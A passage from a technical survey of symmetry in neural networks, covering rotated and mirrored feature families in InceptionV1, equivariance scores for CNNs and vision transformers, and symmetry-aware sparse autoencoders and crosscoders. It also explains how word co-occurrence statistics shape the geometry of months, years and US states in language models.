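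The second network's accuracy was "abysmal", which the researchers attributed to making no effort to tune it. A poor classifier can still have good curve detectors, so the low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison of early features. But it does mean the experiment provides little evidence about which features a good classifier needs, or whether forcing rotation on every layer is a sensible design. The researchers also matched the features by eye and didn't measure how closely the features agreed.

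### Where the families break down

Some families have missing members, and some neurons are wired slightly differently from the rest of their family. The curve detectors leave gaps between the orientations they cover. These gaps may come from studying neurons one at a time. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) re-examined InceptionV1 with newer tools, including the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. SAE features filled most of the gaps, but each one still covered only a small range of orientations. The paper's own tool allows each feature to be a block of several directions in activation space instead of just one, and a single block covered every orientation.

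Fel and colleagues then showed the network synthetic curves at every angle and split the block's activity into Fourier modes. The mode with one cycle per full turn accounted for 59% of the variance, the two-cycle mode for 18% and the three-cycle mode for 12%. The two-cycle mode is the same after a half turn, and they argue that the families that repeat at 180 degrees read from it. The shift argument predicts waves when the similarity between two curves' activations depends only on the angle between them. But any closed loop of activations can be written as a sum of waves, so the evidence is the share of the variance in the lowest three modes, which was far from what a random baseline gave.

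Rotated copies also become less common deeper in InceptionV1, and left–right pairs predominate in the middle layers, such as detectors for dog snouts facing each way or for a human on either side of an animal. Other variations don't form a group. The network has short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog-head detector, but no simple transformation of a photograph lengthens the snouts in it, and repeatedly lengthening a snout never returns it to its original length. Olah and colleagues regard both kinds of variation as essentially the same phenomenon, but they are quite different for making predictions, because without a group there are no irreps to derive.

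Finding families of rotated, mirrored or recoloured features by hand is slow, and researchers have built tools that look for them automatically, including group crosscoders and equivariant sparse autoencoders.

### Why photographs would produce this pattern

Small patches of photographs contain edges and curves at every angle. Horizontal and vertical edges are somewhat more common, but a rotated patch usually still looks like a patch from some other photograph. Whole scenes are usually upright, with dogs on their feet and the sky above the ground, but dogs face left about as often as right, so a mirrored photograph still looks ordinary. Many training recipes also mirror photographs at random, which strengthens this symmetry. Early neurons respond to small patches, and later ones to larger regions and objects, so one would expect mirrored pairs to replace families of rotated features in later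 layers.

The decline of rotated families in the middle layers suggests that the statistics of the photographs matter here, rather than the symmetry of the labels. An upside-down dog is still a dog, so the correct label is invariant under rotation as well as reflection. If label symmetry determined what the network learned, rotated families should be just as common in those layers. But this explanation came after the fact, since Olah and colleagues found the pattern by looking at neurons, not by measuring the symmetry of photographs and predicting what a network should learn from them.

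### Scoring learned equivariance

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced the manual search with a score. A convolutional neuron produces a map of where in the image it responds. To score a neuron for a quarter turn, they rotate the image and record the neuron's new map. They then rotate the maps that all the neurons in the layer gave for the original image, and find the one that correlates best with the new map. A high correlation means some neuron in the layer acts as the rotated copy. To measure invariance, they compare the neuron only with itself. The method works for quarter turns but not for smaller ones, because those don't map the pixel grid onto itself.

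One of their experiments offers evidence about where rotated copies come from. They trained a small convolutional network on three versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because these digits look too much like rotated versions of themselves or of each other. The first version had upright digits. The second had digits turned by random multiples of 90 degrees, with the usual labels. The third also had turned digits, but the network had to report the rotation as well as the digit. The equivariance and invariance scores of the early and middle layers were about the same in all three cases, and only the late layers differed. The early layers scored much higher for equivariance than for invariance, as they would if they contained rotated copies. These copies therefore appeared even when the digits were all upright and rotation had no role in the task. This fits the explanation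 based on local patches, though digits are much simpler than photographs.

Across six ImageNet models, those that were more equivariant to translation were also more accurate. The correlation was moderate in the early and middle layers and almost perfect in the final one. Equivariance to rotation had little correlation with accuracy before the last stages, as one might expect if the test photographs are all upright. Six models is a small sample, and the correlation can't show that equivariance caused the higher accuracy.

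Bruintjes and colleagues also found that randomly cropping the training images increased translation equivariance from the middle layers onwards, while mirroring them made no clear difference. Narrower networks scored higher than wider ones in the hidden layers, which suggests that sharing features between positions is a way to save space. In the intermediate layers, the convolutional networks scored higher than vision transformers for both translation and rotation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of tokens, so its design doesn't impose translation symmetry the way a convolution does.

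A larger study appears to contradict this. In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) transform an image by a tiny amount, run the network, undo the transformation on the output, and measure how fast the result changes as the transformation grows from zero. This rate, the Lie derivative, is zero for a perfectly equivariant network. Class labels should stay the same when the image is transformed, so they don't need the undo step.

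Across 410 image classifiers, more accurate models had lower equivariance error, and at equal accuracy there was no significant difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers. Larger models, more training data and better training recipes all reduced equivariance error more than architectural changes designed to reduce it. A pretrained vision transformer, fine-tuned on digits at every rotation, misclassified 1.14% of test images. Six networks with rotation symmetry built in misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%.

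Convolutional networks lose their expected advantage largely because of aliasing. A pixel grid that is too coarse for a pattern of fine stripes shows broader stripes instead, and when the image shifts, these can move by the wrong distance or in the wrong direction. Shrinking the grid between layers causes aliasing, and so do the simple nonlinear functions that nearly all networks apply to their activations. Aliasing affects both kinds of architecture. All the models were also less equivariant on unfamiliar images, such as medical scans, than on the photographs they had trained on.

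The two studies can both be right, because Bruintjes and colleagues found the convolutional advantage in hidden layers, while Gruver and colleagues compared outputs. *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) supports this reading. It scored hidden layers by how well the spatial pattern of activations for an image predicts the pattern for a slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled copy. A convolutional network's score fell from 0.94 in its early layers to 0.51 at the end. A vision transformer's score began at 0.44, rose to 0.59 and finished at 0.47, so the gap had nearly closed by the end. The results on model size may be compatible for a similar reason, since the advantage of narrow networks was also in the hidden layers and had disappeared by the final layer.

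Some of these measures would miss the families of features that Olah and colleagues described. When an image rotates, activity moves across the pixel grid and also passes from one curve detector to another. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, point out that the Lie-derivative method accounts only for the movement across the grid. It therefore gave high errors to networks that are equivariant by construction, and in one comparison it rated such a network less equivariant than an untrained one. The score that Lin and colleagues use has a similar limitation. This matters less for the comparison of 410 classifiers, because it concerned outputs that should stay the same and two other measures showed similar trends.

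Schlesinger and colleagues propose an alternative measure that doesn't require guessing how the hidden features transform. It records how similar the activations are for each pair of images in a set, then checks whether those similarities stay the same when all the images are rotated. They will if rotation only permutes neurons. But raw pixels also get a perfect score for quarter turns, so a high score doesn't show that a network has learned anything. The measure can still rule out equivariance, provided that the hidden transformation preserves distances. Using it, they found that training on rotated examples increased equivariance for most tasks and architectures, including vision transformers. The task of adding colour to greyscale images was an exception. Lin and colleagues also found a benefit from suitable augmentation, as had Bruintjes and colleagues, and this is now the most consistent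 finding in the area.

### Rotated features in vision transformers

Curve detectors also appear in vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used SAEs to find them in the second layer of one, each tuned to a particular angle and together covering all angles. It also traced how colour-contrast features combine into lines, and lines into one later curve detector, much as in InceptionV1. It estimated the strength of these connections from gradients, which only approximate the effect of changing a feature directly. Still, the two architectures have so little in common that the shared features probably come more from the photographs than from the design.

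Photographs don't seem to determine how deep into a network the rotated features go, however. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, showed striped patterns at 36 orientations to vision transformers trained in five ways. They measured how closely the differences between activations followed the angles between the stripes. In most of the models, this score rose in the early layers and then fell, as the pattern in InceptionV1 suggests. But in one model it collapsed within the first tenth of the layers, while in models from the DINO family, which learn without labels, it lasted until about 60% of the way through. In a model trained to fill in missing patches of images, it was still rising at the last layer. Model size made little difference in four of the five families. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters most, so the symmetry of the data isn't enough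 to predict where rotation gives way to reflection.

Another experiment, in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026), started from a theorem about which structure should appear. A vision transformer had to read a field of arrows from a picture and work out how the field changes from place to place. Every layer up to the final block was built to respect the eight symmetries of a square, but the last attention layer was free to learn anything. That layer had six attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. After training, four heads were rotated or mirrored copies of one another and the other two were each invariant, as the theorem had predicted. The symmetry was exact and known in advance, so the experiment is closer to clock addition than to ImageNet.

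Building symmetry into a network may make little practical difference when there is enough training data. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) compared ordinary vision transformers with versions that had rotation and reflection symmetry built in. The ordinary ones did significantly worse when trained on a tenth of the data, but practically the same when trained on all of it.

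A network can also become invariant to rotation without rotated copies of its features. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to recognise three-dimensional shapes from the coordinates of points on them. Attention compares two points x and y using the score xᵀBy, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is proportional to the inner product of x and y, which stays the same when both points rotate together. After training with 16 rotated versions of each shape, the attention patterns for new shapes barely changed under rotation. This works because each token is a point in space, so rotating a shape rotates every token in the same way. Rotating a photograph moves pixels from one patch to another, so a vision transformer can't use this method directly on its input.

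## Interpretability tools with a symmetry built in

Olah and colleagues found rotated copies of features by searching through a trained network. A researcher can instead assume a symmetry group and build it into the tool that extracts the features. The tool then matches up the copies automatically, which saves a lot of work. But the results partly reflect the group the researcher assumed, so it is harder to tell what they show about the network.

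### Why an ordinary autoencoder may store copies

A layer of a network usually represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Fel and colleagues used on InceptionV1, are small networks trained to separate these concepts. An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by a learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and either penalises the total activity of the latents or allows only a fixed number of them to be active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable feature.

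The penalty pushes the SAE to store rotated copies separately. Suppose that as a curve rotates, the layer's activations travel around a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, are enough to rebuild every point, even though latents can't be negative. A point halfway between two of these directions needs both latents, with a total activity of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents the worst case falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01. Each extra latent lowers the worst case slightly, so the SAE tends to cover the circle with narrow features that each respond to a small range of angles.

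Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added latents, until there were dozens. In a simulation where one common feature could absorb latents in this way, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. But when the data points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs didn't split the shape among many latents. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real networks.

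There is some evidence of copying in real networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found separate SAE features that fill gaps between the known curve detectors. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found a messier pattern in a language model, where some latents covered a small piece of a curved structure and others jointly covered the whole of it, with a good deal of redundancy. In both cases, the SAE outputs a list of features without marking which ones belong together.

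### Group crosscoders

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, adds the missing links by training one dictionary on many transformed versions of each image. The method works as follows:

1. Make 32 versions of an image, consisting of 16 rotations spaced 22.5 degrees apart and a mirrored version of each.
2. Run them all through InceptionV1 and record the activations at one point of the image in the layer called mixed3b, following that point as the image turns. Gorton used ten points per image, chosen to favour strong responses.
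3. Join the 32 activation vectors into one long vector, with one block per transformation.
4. Train an encoder and a decoder on these long vectors. The encoder receives only the block for the original image, but the decoder has to rebuild all 32.

Each learned feature then has its own 32 blocks. Its 90-degree block describes how the layer would respond if a picture containing the feature were turned 90 degrees. If all the blocks are alike, the feature is invariant. If they differ but repeat after some angle, that angle is the feature's period.

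Rotating a feature means sliding its blocks around the circle, and reflecting it means swapping the rotated blocks with the mirrored ones and reversing the order. To check whether two features are rotated or reflected copies of each other, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements of one and keeps the one that best matches the other.

The curve detectors matched themselves only after a full 360-degree turn, while a line detector also matched after 180 degrees. This agrees with what Olah and colleagues had found by hand. Almost any network would give the result for the line, since a line looks the same after a half turn. The result for curves is more informative, because a layer could respond identically to a curve and its upside-down version, but this one doesn't.

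Gorton also mapped all the features in two dimensions, placing similar ones close together. They formed distinct clusters that largely corresponded to the known families. A map of an ordinary SAE's features had much fuzzier boundaries, but some of that difference must come from how similarity was measured. The crosscoder's measure took the best match over all 32 rearrangements, so a feature and its rotated copy counted as nearly identical, while the ordinary SAE's measure didn't consider rearrangements. Gorton also compared the maps only by eye. The experiment didn't change any activations to see how the classifier's output responded, so it shows how features are arranged but gives little evidence of how the network uses them.

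### A matrix for a quarter turn

A group crosscoder needs a block for every transformation, so its dictionary grows with the group. In *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) replace the blocks with one learned matrix, M. They train M so that Mψ(x) is as close as possible to ψ(g·x), where ψ(x) is the activation vector for image x and g is a quarter turn. Multiplying by M twice should then give the activations for a half turn, and so on. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) used learned transformation layers to study how image networks encode changes to their input.

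Erdogan and Lucic's main test images are synthetic, with one of eight simple shapes in each quadrant. They studied a fully connected autoencoder and a convolutional one, both trained to compress and redraw the images, and a pretrained vision transformer. M explained over 97% of the variance in the rotated activations of all three models. In the first version of the study, a baseline that left the activations unchanged explained only 5% for the convolutional model and 49% for the fully connected one, so rotation changed the activations a great deal and M captured nearly all of the change.

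Four quarter turns bring an image back to where it started, so M⁴ should be the identity matrix, though the training objective encourages this without enforcing it. If M⁴ were exactly the identity, the activation space would split into the irreps of the four-turn group: directions that stay fixed, directions that flip sign at each quarter turn, and planes that rotate by 90 degrees.

The high score is less surprising than it looks. Raw pixels would also score perfectly, as they did on the similarity measure of Schlesinger and colleagues, because a quarter turn only rearranges them. An autoencoder keeps enough information to redraw its input, so one could always predict its new activations by redrawing the image, rotating it and encoding it again. The experiment shows that a single linear map predicts them nearly as well. The two autoencoders had also trained on randomly rotated images. The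 vision transformer is better evidence because Erdogan and Lucic used it without further training.

### The 180 questions

The SAE built around M learns to give every rotated version of an image the same latents, so a single latent can represent a shape at every angle. Its decoder uses these latents to reconstruct the activations for the image in one standard orientation, and M then transforms those activations to match the required orientation.

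To test whether the features were useful, Erdogan and Lucic wrote 180 yes-or-no questions about the images. The questions were whether a given shape is present (8), present in a given orientation (28), present in a given quadrant (32), or present in a given orientation and quadrant (112). For each question they selected the few latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" images, rebuilt the activations from those latents alone, and trained a probe on the result.

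They did this for the group of four quarter turns and the group of eight symmetries of a square, which includes reflections. The baselines were an ordinary SAE and an "archetypal" SAE, which keeps its features close to averages of real activations. Each baseline also had a wide version with more latents. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three base models, for SAEs with eight active latents and probes that used four latents. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false "yes" answers.

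| Question | Quarter turns: best baseline | Quarter turns: equivariant SAE | With reflections: best baseline | With reflections: equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape present | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Shape in a given orientation | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Shape in a given quadrant | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Two other versions of the equivariant SAE scored within 0.02 of these figures. A baseline beat all three versions in only one setting, the quadrant questions with reflections and probes that used 16 latents, where the wide ordinary SAE scored 0.64 against 0.60.

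The gains are largest where the answer depends on orientation, which Erdogan and Lucic take as a sign that symmetry helps most where it is most relevant. But some of the gain may come from supplying the orientation to the method. The latents are the same for every rotation of an image, so they can't determine how many times to multiply by M, and the method's equations take that number as an input. The rebuilt activations therefore contain the image's orientation regardless of what the latents captured, while an ordinary SAE has to use some of its latents to record it. This would explain why, under quarter turns, the equivariant SAE is slightly better at detecting a shape in a given orientation than at detecting it in any orientation, even though the first task should be harder. In the first version of the study, probes that read the latents directly did worse on the orientation-dependent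 questions, as expected.

The cleanest comparison is therefore the first row, where orientation doesn't matter and the gain is about 0.07. But the equivariant SAEs rebuilt activations less accurately than ordinary ones at the same sparsity.

### Useful features and the network's own computation

Better probe scores show that assuming a symmetry helps a researcher read information out of a network, but the network may not compute with that symmetry. M is part of the tool, and the three base models don't have to multiply by it.

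A probe can also read a property perfectly even when no operation on the activations can transform it. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of an encoder that receives two numbers, u and v, and keeps only u. A probe can read u perfectly. But if u and v swap places in the input, the encoder stores v instead, and v can't be computed from u alone. In general, a transformation of the input corresponds to some operation on the activations only if inputs that produce the same activations still do so after they are transformed.

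Sun tested this for colour in four pretrained vision models by rotating every hue around the colour wheel. Sun fitted a linear operator, much like M, to predict the recoloured activations, then measured whether the later computation responded as it would to a truly recoloured image. A score of 1 means that it did, and 0 means that the operator was no better than leaving the activations alone. In the two convolutional networks, the score fell between the earliest and last of four depths, from 0.60 to 0.10 for ResNet-50 and from 0.71 to 0.15 for ConvNeXt. In two vision transformers, it had dropped to 0.21 and 0.10 by the third depth. Hue rotations form a group at every depth, but one linear operator describes their effect on the activations poorly at later depths.

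Sun also tried a random, unfitted operator. It got the best score on a geometric measure at 15 of 42 sites, but at all 15 it made the downstream behaviour worse than doing nothing. A good geometric fit is therefore weak evidence without a check of how the operator affects the rest of the network.

In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) built the symmetry into a network, then compared it with an unconstrained one. They trained small transformers to classify a new point from labelled examples in the prompt. Renaming the classes or reordering the coordinates of every point shouldn't affect the method, so they applied a new random reordering inside each layer on every run, then undid it. The weights became regular enough to read as a formula. At each layer, points with similar coordinates and labels pull on one another, which shifts both their coordinates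 and their labels.

The constrained and unconstrained models gave the correct class nearly the same probability (R² above 0.98 over 10,000 tasks, after averaging five training runs of each). They also responded similarly to small changes in the new point and relied on the same examples. These similarities are stronger support than probe scores, though two networks can behave alike and still compute differently. This was an easy case for symmetry because the group was exact and the researchers knew it in advance.

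### When the assumed group is wrong

An ordinary SAE also has assumptions built in. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that common designs rely on the assumption that a flat boundary separates each concept from the others, or that concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit these assumptions. Building in a symmetry group adds another assumption, and if it is wrong, the SAE will probably merge things that the network keeps separate. For example, an SAE built for half turns would tend to represent a handwritten 6 and a 9 as one feature in two orientations, even if the classifier treats them as unrelated digits.

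The fit of M gives some warning, because it should drop if rotation doesn't act linearly on the activations. In the current version of their study, Erdogan and Lucic also tried real images, and M explained 94–95% of the variance for galaxies and 88–89% for blood cells. But neither has a right way up, so rotation is still close to a true symmetry of the data. The fit could also stay high when the network doesn't use the symmetry, as the raw-pixel case shows.

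The method also needs a standard orientation for each image, and for a blood cell any choice is arbitrary. In a toy model with known features, choosing the standard orientations at random made the results more variable and slightly worse, but the equivariant SAE still recovered most of the features. That toy model had the right symmetry by construction, and neither method has been tested with a deliberately wrong group to see whether it still produces tidy families. InceptionV1's middle layers would be a good place to try this, since left–right pairs are common there and rotated families are rare. Gorton applied the crosscoder only to mixed3b, where rotated families were already known.

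Researchers can also group features first and look for a symmetry afterwards. Fel and colleagues' block-based tool does this, since it assumes no symmetry group. Bhalla and colleagues start from an ordinary SAE and group latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another. Narrow detectors for different values of the same property rarely fire together, so their method can link these detectors without anyone specifying a symmetry group first.

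## Months, years and places in language models

The symmetry-based tools for image networks require a researcher to choose a group in advance. For language models, Karkada and colleagues instead looked for the symmetry in text. They counted how often each pair of months appears together in Wikipedia and found that the count depends mainly on the interval between the two months. January appears with February about as often as June appears with July, but January appears with August less often.

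They used this symmetry to derive how a model should arrange the months, and did the same for historical years and US states. Other researchers had already found most of these arrangements in language models, so much of the theory explains known results, but it also made two new predictions.

### From word counts to coordinates

Let P(i, j) be the probability that two nearby words are i and j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the overall frequencies of the two words. For unrelated words, P(i, j) = P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures how far each pair departs from this:

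M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The entry M(i, j) is 0 if words i and j appear together as often as they would by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. When the frequency is close to chance, M(i, j) is very close to the logarithm of P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)), a standard measure of word association.

Word embeddings take their coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, M, each scaled by √|λ|, where λ is its eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues built M from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 25,000 most common words. They calculated the embeddings directly from M rather than training a network.

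The symmetry assumption is that M(i, j) depends only on the distance between i and j. By the shift argument, the coordinates of the months are then sine and cosine waves, however M depends on distance. Predicting the size of each wave also requires knowing how association fades with distance. An exponential decay, exp(−distance/σ), fitted the counts well for both months and years. The value of σ, which sets how slowly the association fades, was estimated from the word counts and not from the embeddings.

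### The predicted shapes

For the months, let x run from −1 to 1 over the year. Up to an overall scale, the predicted coordinates are

a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), and so on,

where aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²)) and kₙ = πn. (The formula for aₙ is exact only in the limit of closely spaced points.) Faster waves are smaller, so the first two components form a circle. But the two-cycle wave is always more than half as tall as the one-cycle wave, so in three dimensions the circle bends into a saddle.

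Historical years don't wrap around, so the shift argument doesn't apply to them directly. Karkada and colleagues solved this case exactly for exponential decay, in the limit of closely spaced years. The components alternate between sine and cosine waves, with the same formula for aₙ, but the frequencies must satisfy conditions at the two ends of the range: tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines. With σ = 1, the first three waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. The first two together trace an open horseshoe, and the later ones add ripples.

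US states are unevenly spaced, so the eigenvectors of their association matrix have no simple formula. Karkada and colleagues assumed that association decays exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map.

The first new prediction was that plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, because both are sine waves. An oscilloscope draws the same kind of looping figure from two oscillating signals. For the dates of the year, plotting a one-cycle wave against a two-cycle wave gives an arch or a figure of eight, depending on how the waves line up.

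The second new prediction was about linear probes that read a date or a location from the top r components. Such a probe approximates a straight line with a sum of waves, and its error comes from the high-frequency waves missing from those components. The theory predicts that the squared error falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the underlying quantity. Halving the squared error would take about twice as many components for dates (D = 1) and four times as many for places on a map (D = 2).

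### How well the predictions held up

Karkada and colleagues compared the predictions with their Wikipedia embeddings and with two models from Google: Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns a passage of text into a single vector.

| Pattern | Status when the theory appeared | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Months on a circle | Already known | Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma 2 2B |
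| Years along a rippled curve | Already known | Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma 2 2B |
| Slow waves across the US states | Partly known, since probes could already read latitude and longitude | Wikipedia embeddings, EmbeddingGemma, Gemma 2 2B |
| Lissajous curves | New prediction | Wikipedia embeddings |
| Decoding error falling as r^(−1/D) | New prediction | Wikipedia embeddings |

The predicted shapes matched well overall, and most exceptions had an identifiable cause. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has unusually many articles about those years. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. For the states, the first component of Gemma's activations mostly separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the comparison.

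The agreement with the Wikipedia embeddings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers calculated those embeddings from the same matrix they had used to fit the decay. The comparison therefore tests whether Wikipedia is symmetric enough for the formulas to work, not how a network learns. Gemma 2 2B is a better test because it learned by predicting the next token and nobody fitted the theory to its activations. But that comparison covered only the model's leading components, and the researchers judged the match for the states by eye.

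Both new predictions were tested only on the Wikipedia embeddings. The Lissajous curves appeared as predicted, including for the 365 dates of the year when each date was treated as a single word. However, smoothness alone can produce sine-shaped components, so these curves aren't specific to symmetry.

The decoding test used probes trained on 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as the number of components, r, increased. The test error rose sharply near r = 60, where a probe has enough components to fit its training years exactly, but a penalty on large probe weights removed this peak. The proof assumes that the range wraps around, which years don't, so the test didn't quite match the theorem.

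### Erasing the months' connections

If the circle comes from how often months appear together, it should disappear when that information is removed. Karkada and colleagues set all 144 month–month entries of M to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as expected by chance. They edited only the matrix, so the counts for all other pairs stayed the same. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

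The months still formed a circle in the right order. The axes were chosen without "May" because its other meaning distorts its position. The inner products between the months' embeddings even came close to the erased entries.

This result rules out the simplest version of the theory, in which the circle depends only on the months' own block of the matrix. The information must also be in the months' relationships with other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August".

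To test this, Karkada and colleagues built a small matrix from the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month–month entries set to zero. The embeddings recovered the order of the months, but not when the number words "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

The choice of seasonal words was somewhat circular, because Karkada and colleagues picked them using a score that already included each month's place in the calendar. Randomly chosen words are a fairer test. The reconstruction also improved with more random words, but more slowly than with seasonal words.

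### A hidden time of year

Karkada and colleagues explain the result with a model in which a hidden variable, the time of year, affects many words at once. Each word i has a favourite time tᵢ. At time t, its frequency is

P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is highest at zero, falls steadily up to half a year away, and averages to zero over the year. Suppose that, at any given time of year, words occur independently of one another. Averaging over the year then gives

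P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)],

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. Co-occurrence now depends only on the interval between the two words' favourite times, so the symmetry follows from the model and needs no separate assumption.

For example, suppose g is a cosine wave, and every seasonal word is 1.5 times as common as usual at its peak and half as common as usual six months later. Two words with the same peak then appear together 1.125 times as often as they would by chance, and two words with opposite peaks 0.875 times as often. The effect is weak for any one pair, but with 1,000 such words spread evenly over the year, M has two leading eigenvalues of about 63 each, and no other eigenvalue is larger than about 4 in absolute value.

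Setting the month–month entries to zero in this example can't change any eigenvalue by more than about 0.75. A small change to a matrix can thoroughly mix two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close, but it barely affects those whose eigenvalues are far from the rest. The leading two eigenvalues here are far from the others, so their eigenvectors would turn towards the other eigenvectors by less than a tenth of a degree. The two can still mix with each other, but that only rotates the circle. In general, the gaps grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the effect of removing the connections among the twelve months stays the same size.

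This also explains why the circle appears only in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. An embedding with as many dimensions as there are words would also include the weak eigenvectors, which in the simplest case would bring back the zeros. For the same reason, small embeddings can filter out noise. Karkada and colleagues found that low-dimensional word embeddings matched the map of US states more closely.

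Real text has many hidden variables besides the season. In an extended model, each word also has yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is plural. If these attributes affect co-occurrence independently of the season, they take up separate directions and the circle remains.

### From word embeddings to transformers

The proofs cover word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. They don't explain why a transformer, whose activations depend on all the preceding text, should show the same shapes. The ablation doesn't explain this either, because Karkada and colleagues didn't train a language model on text without month pairs. They point to evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complicated patterns, in which case later learning would build on those statistics. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*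 (2026) adds some support, reporting that a corpus-wide average of attention in real transformers correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics.

Even for word embeddings, the simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues proved a version that allows for them, but it requires a calculation over the whole vocabulary, so they used the simpler version for their plots. This is why the plots usually show the correct relative sizes of the waves but not the correct absolute sizes.

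The co-occurrence theory describes fixed word vectors, not how a model uses context to work out the meaning of an ambiguous word such as "May". When Gemma 2 2B receives only the name of a month, "May" sits off the circle in every layer, presumably because it is also a common verb. When the prompt is "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer as the model uses the context to work out which meaning applies. The published circles for Gemma 2 2B come from prompts that give this context.

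Karkada and colleagues also noted that their theory didn't cover hierarchies, such as an owl being a bird and a bird being an animal. Two of them, Nava and Wyart, have since extended it in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026). They used WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and found that association between words decays roughly exponentially with the number of links separating them.

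In a balanced tree of words, swapping the two branches below any word leaves the distances between words unchanged. Nava and Wyart used this symmetry to derive the eigenvectors. In a small tree of organisms, the first eigenvector depends only on how general a word is, and the second separates animals from plants. The next two share an eigenvalue and separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

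Researchers tested the prediction on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The leading eigenvectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled labels did, both in word embeddings and in the output vectors that the language model Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. The researchers excluded ambiguous words. The theory still doesn't cover how transformers learn.

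### Distances along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the concept instead of the text. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the dates of the year and the number of days separating them. They assume that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the activations (the cosine of the angle between them) falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows. From this they prove that lengths along the curve the activations form are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends. Researchers can test this result without access to a model's training text, but it doesn't predict the curve's shape.

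The dates of the year passed the test in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, with a correlation of 0.97 between distance along the curve and days apart. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the years of the twentieth century lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but they failed the test because recent years were further apart than earlier ones. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), counting back from GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale, 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as 1900 to 1909.

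This conflicts with the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on the number of years between two dates, which would make the two stretches equally long. A symmetry could still hold on the logarithmic scale, where a shift multiplies the number of years before 2019. Choosing the right action also mattered for networks trained to multiply modulo a prime. But Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, and they tested it on one century in one small model.

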